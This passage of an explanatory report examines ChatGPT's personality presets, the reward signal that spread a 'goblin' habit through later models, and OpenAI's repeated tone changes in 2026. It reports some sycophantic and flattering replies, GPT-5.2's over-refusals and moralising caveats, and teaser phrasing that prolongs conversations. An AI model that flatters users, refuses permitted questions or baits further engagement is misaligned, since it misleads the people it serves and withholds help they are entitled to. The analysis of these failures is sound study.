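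- **User:** a user can override these, but only explicitly.
- **Guideline:** a hint is enough, such as the user's own casual tone.

"Be warm" is a guideline, so ChatGPT can be less warm if a user seems to want that. "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" are at the user level, which is above guidelines. OpenAI says that customization in ChatGPT "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". The Friendly preset can therefore make an answer kinder, but it should not make ChatGPT call a bad business plan good. The rules forbid even white lies, so if someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, ChatGPT should not say it is sure she will.

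This makes honesty harder to change than tone, but users can still override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction. This is reasonable, since someone writing satire may want invented government statistics. But a user could also write "Always tell me my work is brilliant" in their custom instructions. It is unclear whether OpenAI would treat that as an explicit request, which ChatGPT should follow, or as customization, which should not override the rule against sycophancy.

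The protection against harmful attachment is stronger. A root-level rule bars ChatGPT from taking part in a relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human relationships. A user might get praise by asking for it, but no instruction should get ChatGPT to encourage them to give up their friends.

Testing is needed to show whether the presets leave honesty unchanged. In August, OpenAI said that all four presets met or exceeded its internal standard for reducing sycophancy, but it gave no scores. It did not repeat the claim for the new presets in its November announcement.

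The examples on OpenAI's help page are mildly encouraging. When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago without replying, Efficient says, "You are assuming intent from silence", while Friendly says the other person might have got busy. Both make the same point, that an hour's silence means little. But OpenAI chose the examples, and none requires ChatGPT to tell a user that their work is poor.

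One description on the same page undermines the claim that only the tone changes. OpenAI recommends Candid for decisions "where sugarcoating would get in the way", which suggests that other settings do sugarcoat. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should not sugarcoat by default. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it, and GPT-5.1's answer about the spilled coffee is a small example.

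The Oxford experiments are another reason for caution, because a system prompt asking a model to be warm sometimes made it less accurate. ChatGPT's presets may do much better. OpenAI could test this by asking every preset the same factual questions, and publish the error rates.

The results would matter most for the Friendly preset, because someone who picks it from a menu has no reason to expect less accurate answers, unlike someone who tells ChatGPT to agree with everything.

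## How the Nerdy preset spread goblins through later models

ChatGPT's personality presets are different instructions given to the same model. OpenAI withdrew one of them, Nerdy, in mid-March 2026. Six weeks later, in *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI explained that rewarding the model for being nerdy had also rewarded it for mentioning goblins, and that the habit had apparently spread to its replies to people who had never chosen the preset. This is the best-documented case of a reward for one style affecting replies where that style wasn't intended.

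### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed. It has not published the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare after the increase.

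The habit became hard to miss with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 estimated that the words came up in more than half of their conversations. Their examples included "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and this time found a connection to Nerdy.

Goblin mentions fell when OpenAI retired the preset, but rose again with GPT-5.5 in April. That model never had a Nerdy preset in ChatGPT, but its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex, the company's programming tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on his blog on April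 28. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI published its explanation on April 29.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, which had plotted how often successive GPT models used such words. Arena said the plot confirmed the habit. It also said it had not instructed the models to avoid creatures.

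### The evidence against Nerdy

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its relative rate:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

An average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as an average response without the preset. Nerdy responses may have been longer, and people who choose such a preset may talk more about fantasy games, but neither seems likely to explain a difference that large.

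OpenAI also compared GPT-5.2, from December, with GPT-5.4. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and PC Gamer reported these figures from OpenAI's chart.

| Preset | Change in "goblin" mentions | GPT-5.4's rate as a multiple of GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
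| Efficient, Professional | Slight fall | Just under 1 |

Users' interests probably did not change enough in three months to explain a fortyfold increase. The chart may also help explain why OpenAI didn't identify Nerdy sooner. If the 78-fold difference describes GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions grew about as much in the other presets together as in Default, then Nerdy responses from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses did (78 × 1.64 / 39.8).

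Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explains some of the whimsy. To find out why it was increasing, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

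The reward probably did tend to score the creatures higher, although OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with higher scores for the creatures in 16 of them. If the reward had no such tendency and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 75 tries, and less often with more datasets.

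It is less certain that the reward favored the words themselves, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of bold text and emoji by changing only the formatting. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with "problem" in otherwise identical answers and scored both versions, but it did not report such a test. Either way, the model would have learned to associate goblins with high scores.

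### How the habit reached other presets

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that creature words in the model's answers increased during training by nearly the same relative proportion with or without the prompt.

The habit can spread beyond the Nerdy preset because all the presets share one set of weights. Training can make "goblin" more likely only after the Nerdy prompt or more likely everywhere, and the reward doesn't favor the first outcome over the second.

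Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 1,000 Nerdy answers (the numbers are invented). If training doubles its general tendency to mention them, both rates double. Nerdy answers still mention goblins ten times as often, so a habit can spread to all answers and still look specific to one preset. If training also doubles the effect of the Nerdy prompt, from ten times the ordinary rate to twenty, the Nerdy rate quadruples while the ordinary rate only doubles.

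OpenAI's training data looks like the first case, but its chart of released models looks more like an extreme version of the second, since Nerdy's rate rose about 40-fold and Default's only 1.6-fold. GPT-5.4's default users therefore saw a much smaller increase than "nearly the same relative proportion" might suggest. OpenAI did not explain why the training data and the chart differ. The data may have come from a different model or stage of training, or other training may have kept Default's rate down.

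#### The feedback loop

OpenAI thinks reused training data then spread the habit further, in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on those examples becomes even more likely to use the word.

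The fourth step can carry a habit from one model to the next. For example, an answer explaining an insurance policy might be clear and correct but also mention a goblin. If developers select that answer for its clarity, they also teach the next model to mention goblins. If they leave out the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to do this in ordinary answers.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

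OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's preference, the parallel increase during training and the goblins in the data. It is reasonable to infer that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit, but OpenAI wrote only that the evidence "suggests" this. The company has not reported training a copy of the model without that reward, or without the reused answers, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

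The explanation also does not cover where the first goblins came from. Gizmodo reported that some users had noticed them for at least a year, which would mean since about April 2025, four months before the first presets. OpenAI said the pattern might have started before GPT-5.1. The Nerdy reward probably amplified a habit the model already had.

#### Testing the spread on smaller models

An experiment published in October 2026 suggests that this existing habit may have mattered. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. One of their prompts was almost word for word the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

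In one part of the study, researchers trained some models with no system prompt, some with a particular one, and some first without a prompt and then with one. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three prompts.

| Training | Tested with the particular prompt | Tested with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Particular prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
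| No system prompt, then particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training under one prompt hardly affected answers under other prompts. But in models that had already learned the habit without a prompt, the same training increased how often it appeared under other prompts from 46.4% to 68%.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. In their account, training changes this default when the training prompt produces a similar persona, but the effects mostly stay limited to that prompt when it produces a very different one. Across 120 trained models and four kinds of behavior, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt was closer to the default. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrowly the habit stayed with that prompt averaged 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for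 the other.

If large models behave similarly, the Nerdy reward would not necessarily have spread goblins by itself. Spread would have become more likely once goblins entered the model's ordinary training data, and OpenAI's loop would put more of them there with each generation. But Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples that all contained the word, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning in which goblins were presumably much rarer. Their results make the loop more plausible but don't show that it happened in ChatGPT.

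### Fixes and criticism

OpenAI retired the preset, removed the reward signal that favored goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. The instruction in Codex was a temporary fix for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published a command for programmers who wanted to remove it.

Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer called it a "band aid solution" to tell a model prone to mentioning goblins not to mention them, and he doubted that this addressed the root cause. His description fits the Codex instruction, which did not change the model's weights. Retiring Nerdy had the same limitation. If Nerdy produced two-thirds of the mentions, moving its users to other presets would cut the total by about two-thirds even if the model had not changed.

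Removing the reward signal is closer to a real fix than filtering, which catches only words that somebody has thought to look for. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that goblins are funny and easy to count, but a favorite sentence structure, a type of joke or a reluctance to say anything negative could spread in the same way without leaving a word to search for. Overfamiliarity is a trait of this kind. OpenAI's investigation began with complaints about it, but the company's account explains the goblins and does not return to those complaints.

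Even the goblins were hard to find with simple tests. Just before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported about an hour of experiments on five GPT models. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post treated these results as evidence against training from human feedback as the cause, and slightly favored the models' coding personas as the explanation.

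A one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, though, and if a habit appears in one answer in 20, ten tries would miss it about 60% of the time. A commenter under the post did get goblins after asking GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor. When they told it they liked the goblins, it put goblins and tiny hats in every other reply.

Christoph Riedl, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, blamed commercial pressure. He told Northeastern Global News that companies have limited capacity to test their models and may commit a data center to training for months before they discover an unwanted habit. GPT-5.5 fits that description. "This time it's goblins and next time it's something else," he said, and he thought OpenAI was lucky that the habit was harmless.

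OpenAI said the investigation had produced new tools for auditing models' behavior and fixing problems "at their root", but did not describe them. It had already published one related method in January. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown faults from the way users respond. This could help with habits that annoy people, but would probably be less good at finding ones they enjoy, such as flattery.

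#### What this means for the other presets

OpenAI can give each preset its own prompt and reward, but it can't assume that what the model learns for one preset won't affect the others. Rewarding warmth under Friendly might also make the default warmer, or more agreeable, for people who never chose Friendly. OpenAI has not reported that this happened. To check for such effects, it would have to test the default and every other preset after training any one of them. Removing a preset from the menu doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

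Zhao and colleagues tested a way to confine such habits to the prompt used in training. While training a model under one prompt, they also penalized it for changing the answers it would have given with no system prompt. Without the penalty, a model trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 61% and 4.5%. Results were similar for a second model.

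The method could suit presets well because it limits the spread without weakening the personality that users chose. But it preserves the default as it was before the new training, so if the default already mentioned goblins, it would keep mentioning them.

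## 2026: repeated changes to the default tone

OpenAI deliberately changed ChatGPT's default style at least seven times between January 22 and June 24, 2026, or about once every three and a half weeks. This count excludes the goblins, which were an accident.

| Date | Default model | What OpenAI said it changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational; better at adapting its tone to the context |
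| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured; most important information first |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Less "cringe"; fewer refusals, caveats and moralizing openings |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer gratuitous emoji |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer long or bullet-heavy answers; more natural in everyday conversation |
| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More conversational |

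### Conversational, then measured

Some users disliked GPT-5.2's tone within days of its release in December 2025. Six weeks after the release, OpenAI edited the system prompt to make the default tone more conversational. In its model release notes, OpenAI gave no reason for the edit, but reminded users that they could pick another style or adjust warmth and emoji in settings.

Nineteen days later, OpenAI made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI also released this update through the API, which doesn't use ChatGPT's system prompt, so this time it had presumably changed the model itself.

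The two changes are compatible, since ChatGPT can be both easy to talk to and measured. The February update may have been a correction, because OpenAI would have had little reason to calm the January version down if it had been happy with it. But OpenAI may also have started work on the update before anyone complained about the January version.

### "Stop. Take a breath."

OpenAI was more forthcoming when it released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant's tone could feel "cringe", meaning that the model could be overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about what users wanted or felt. Its example was the phrase "Stop. Take a breath." A user who asks why a spreadsheet formula isn't working hasn't said they are upset, and telling them to calm down may upset them.

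GPT-5.2's replies treated users as fragile, which is a different fault from the flattery of April 2025, when ChatGPT's replies called people geniuses. OpenAI had already warned against "lapsing into therapy speak" in its Model Spec, but the guidance did not prevent it.

One possible source is OpenAI's work on mental health. In October 2025, it trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of distress and respond in language that "feels supportive and grounding". OpenAI has not linked that training to the later complaints. But a model trained this way will sometimes detect distress where there is none, and because most people writing to ChatGPT aren't in distress, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections.

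Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages come from someone in distress (the numbers are invented). A model that recognizes 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will give soothing replies to 90 messages that need one and 495 that don't. If OpenAI makes the model less sensitive, so that it recognizes 80% and wrongly flags 1%, those numbers fall to 80 and 99. Almost 400 fewer messages get an annoying reply, but ten more from people in distress get a brisk one. The second model would probably get better thumbs ratings whether or not it was the better model.

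#### OpenAI's own examples

GPT-5.2 Instant had also refused questions it could safely answer, and users found it preachy. When someone asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot, its reply began with a long explanation that it could not help anyone hit a real target, then gave the physics anyway. GPT-5.3 responded with an offer to help and questions about the bow and the arrow.

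OpenAI's example of the new tone is less convincing. A user had asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 began by saying "you're not broken, and it's not just you", which OpenAI called unnecessary and unhelpful. GPT-5.3 began with much the same reassurance in the third person, saying that many people struggle with dating there and that "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them".

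GPT-5.3 then wrote that dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people" and that the user "might not be the problem". It also mentioned that the user was about to move to New York, presumably drawing on memory or earlier chats. Unless those contained good evidence about the user's love life, the answer was flattery.

It was also longer and had more than twice as many bullet points:

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
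|---|---|---|
| Length | About 340 words | About 480 words |
| Numbered sections | 6 | 9 |
| Bullet points | 25 | 53 |

Across the four pairs of answers in the announcement, GPT-5.2 used four emoji and GPT-5.3 used eight, including a mailbox at the end of a sad poem about a mailman's last day. OpenAI chose the pairs, and four are far too few to establish an average. But it presumably chose answers it liked, and in May it announced reductions in emoji and bullet points.

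OpenAI gave figures for GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy but none for its tone. On questions in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, its hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than that of earlier models with web search and 19.7% lower without it. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% with search and 9.6% without.

GPT-5.3 was meant to be less effusive and was more accurate, which fits the Oxford finding that warmer models make more mistakes. But it also differed from its predecessors in many other ways, so the change of tone may not be what made it more accurate.

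OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could still sound stilted or overly literal in some languages, including Japanese and Korean. A default tone that OpenAI adjusted in response to complaints in English may therefore come across differently in Japanese.

### Teasers

On March 16, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". It also listed "If you want…", which can introduce either a teaser or an ordinary offer of help. For example, if someone asks when a train leaves, "I can also look up the return times" is an offer, while "Most people make one mistake on this route" is a teaser because it doesn't say what the mistake is.

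ChatGPT was already ending answers with offers to say more before GPT-5.3. In OpenAI's examples from two weeks earlier, both models ended an answer about baseball with "If you want, I can also…". GPT-5.3 offered to explain why the offseason had felt quieter than expected, which it called "an interesting signal about MLB's next phase".

OpenAI did not say how its models had learned to do this. Human raters may prefer answers that suggest a next step, and the models may have learned to exaggerate this. A/B tests that measure usage could also favor teasers, because a user who responds to one sends at least one more message. In April 2025, a tester criticized the flattering update as too eager to keep conversations going.

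Removing the teasers suggests that OpenAI was willing to lose some messages to make ChatGPT less irritating. The change is still consistent with seeking growth, because the reported goal of the company's "Code Orange" was more daily users, and people may return more often to a chatbot that irritates them less. OpenAI has not said how the change affected usage.

### Fewer emoji, fewer bullets

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default on May 5 and promised fewer gratuitous emoji. On May 28, the company updated it to be easier to read and "better paced in practical help tasks", with fewer answers that were too long or had too many bullet points. An update on June 24 made it more conversational.

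Shortening answers was probably harder than reducing emoji, since voters on Chatbot Arena had favored long answers but were indifferent, on average, to emoji. If OpenAI's reward models learn from similar choices, each new round of training will push toward longer answers, and the company will have to keep correcting for it.

This may be why the same complaints keep returning. OpenAI had already reduced emoji and nested lists in March 2025, but if the training method continues to reward formatting, reducing it in one model won't stop the next from learning it again.

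### Swearing and flattery

In August and September, while OpenAI was moving ChatGPT to GPT-5.6, users complained about swearing and flattery. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* gave a first-hand account of more swearing and reported that others had noticed it too. A default that adapts its tone to the user would probably swear more with people who swear. That would be reasonable, unless ChatGPT kept swearing when the same person asked for help with a condolence letter. Nobody appears to have counted the swearing, so a few memorable replies could have made it seem more common than it was.

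The flattery complaint was more serious, because OpenAI had been trying to reduce sycophancy for more than a year. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users thought the flattery was as bad as ever. The writer tried five ways to make ChatGPT flatter and agree, and reported that the results did not match this complaint.

Five tests can't settle the question. GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies to 14.5% of OpenAI's test prompts in 2025, and a model with that rate would have about a 46% chance of answering five independent prompts without flattery. A writer trying to provoke flattery may also write more obvious prompts than someone who hopes to hear that their novel is finished. The tests are still some evidence against the claim that ChatGPT will flatter *anyone*, since a model that did so should have failed most of them.

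Others complained about the writing. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) collected Reddit posts from one week in August in which users of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini said the models had become wordier, more performative and less reliable. Some users had gone back to older versions. The site documents the harms of AI, so it was looking for complaints. It also included the view that the models might have become more capable even as their prose got worse.

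People said the same about three companies' products, so a single decision at OpenAI could not have caused it. Similar training methods could have, if human and automated judges across companies favor long answers that sound clever. A fashion for complaining about AI prose could also have caused it, and a week of Reddit posts is not enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

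The next big change was in how answers look. On October 7, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most paid plans got Sol, while free users and the cheaper Go plan got Luna. The new models came with Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT add diagrams, side-by-side comparisons, calculators and games to an answer. In *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, Wheatley (2026) considered the change a clear visual improvement.

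OpenAI says ChatGPT can choose the format automatically and still answer in plain text when that works best. An interactive bill splitter is more useful than a paragraph of arithmetic when six people have shared a dinner. But earlier models misjudged the format when they put headings and icons on an email, and overusing interactive elements could be more distracting than overusing emoji.

OpenAI announced no change to the default tone in its ChatGPT release notes from mid-August to the end of October. The tone may have changed anyway, because GPT-6 was a new model. In September, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to Thinking models, except for safety reasons. This should have made the tone more consistent, since OpenAI had blamed such switches for some of GPT-5's coldness.

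In late November, OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation. According to Levytam, it improves image understanding, instruction following and web research. Better instruction following should make the tone settings more reliable, though none of these improvements is about personality.

Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of GPT-5.6 considered GPT-6.2 inferior and that users called the change "painful". GPT-5.6 had been in ChatGPT for less than five months. The reaction resembles the one to GPT-4o's removal, though "inferior" can refer to a model's abilities as well as its manner. Blake does not indicate how many people felt this way.

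The main ways to change the tone were still the presets, custom instructions, and the controls for warmth, enthusiasm, lists and emoji. OpenAI announced no changes to the presets or controls between mid-August and the end of October, but it plans to retire custom GPTs, which some people have used to give ChatGPT a particular voice. It says users will be able to move to plugins, which can also hold reusable instructions.

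### The October Model Spec

On October 29, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and removed most of its detailed guidance on style. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, had a section called "Be approachable", which set a default style of "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Another section covered formatting, including bullet points.

The new version of the Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

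That reasoning applies well to tone. OpenAI could have banned "Take a breath" in February, teasers in March and swearing in August, but the next model would have had another annoying habit. A model that understood why people dislike being patronized would not need those bans.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. Care, the value closest to warmth, means paying attention to affected people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing dependable work. A model could do all this without sounding friendly.

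The Spec is stricter about flattery. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the rule as not telling people what the model thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America describes a narrower rule, under which the model should approach questions objectively unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not guess that they want one. So ChatGPT may match the style of someone who always writes casually and with emoji, but if they have spent three conversations complaining about their sister, it should not conclude that they want it to take their side.

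The Spec also criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the Spec, the model should consider how a user might react if they had more information or more time to think. For instance, it can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it should not decide for them, which would risk "paternalism or worse", according to the Spec.

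This comes close to describing what went wrong in April 2025, when a reward for quick approval helped make ChatGPT flattering. It is less of a safeguard against a model that people keep using for months and later wish they had used less, because their approval lasts longer and they may not regret anything at the time.

#### What the revision leaves open

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, considers the new Spec similar to the old one overall but objects to some of the removals. OpenAI said it was deleting style guidance when it removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, but Mowshowitz writes that "loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire."

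He has a point, because those sections could affect what a model does as well as how it sounds. A curious model might ask why someone wants to quit their job before helping with the resignation letter. But valuing care and human agency could lead it to ask the same question, so how much is lost in practice depends on how OpenAI trains its models, which the Spec doesn't settle.

Even when ChatGPT adapts to each person, it needs a default tone for new users, who have not yet expressed any preferences. Outsiders could read in the old Spec what OpenAI was aiming for and complain when a model missed it. With most of that guidance gone, OpenAI makes more of the decision through training data and reward signals, which it does not publish.

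Testing models against the new Spec may also be harder, because testers can count how often a model uses therapy speak but may disagree about whether an answer shows care. Style and substance are harder to separate in a model than in a document, as the Oxford experiments on warmth showed.

Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with it. OpenAI is also exploring new ways to train models on the values, but had published no results when it announced the revision.

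### Whether the swings are getting smaller

The argument for expecting smaller swings in tone is that OpenAI has been making narrower corrections. In April 2025 it withdrew an entire model, and that August it brought one back after a day of protest. The updates of March 16 and May 28, 2026, dealt with teasers, overlong answers and bullet points. In March 2026 OpenAI also said it was working to keep ChatGPT's personality more consistent across updates and preserve a "familiar and stable experience".

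OpenAI announced four more style changes within four months. They may well have been small, but its notes on the January, February, March and May 28 updates gave no measurements of tone, and words such as "natural" and "conversational" could describe a slight adjustment or a large one. OpenAI didn't withdraw any of these updates, but that doesn't prove they were small either. The version it withdrew in April 2025 was dangerous as well as annoying, and a model can become much colder or chattier without giving OpenAI a reason to withdraw it.

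The evidence on tone in 2026 is mostly announcements and anecdotes. The main exception is OpenAI's count of how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins. These mentions became more common under the default personality while the company was describing its updates as improvements in tone. This is only one verbal habit, but it shows that a model's style can drift in ways that aren't described in the release notes.

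A better test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could send the same few hundred prompts to every default model, several times each, and count the words, bullet points and emoji in the replies. They could also include prompts that state false beliefs or bad plans and measure how often each model endorses them. If the differences between successive versions shrank, the swings in tone would be getting smaller.

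Anyone testing changes in the default tone would have to use ChatGPT itself. The January change was an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt, so a test of GPT-5.2 Instant through the API would probably have missed it. Testing would also have to start before each model disappears from ChatGPT, which for GPT-5.1 was less than four months after its release.
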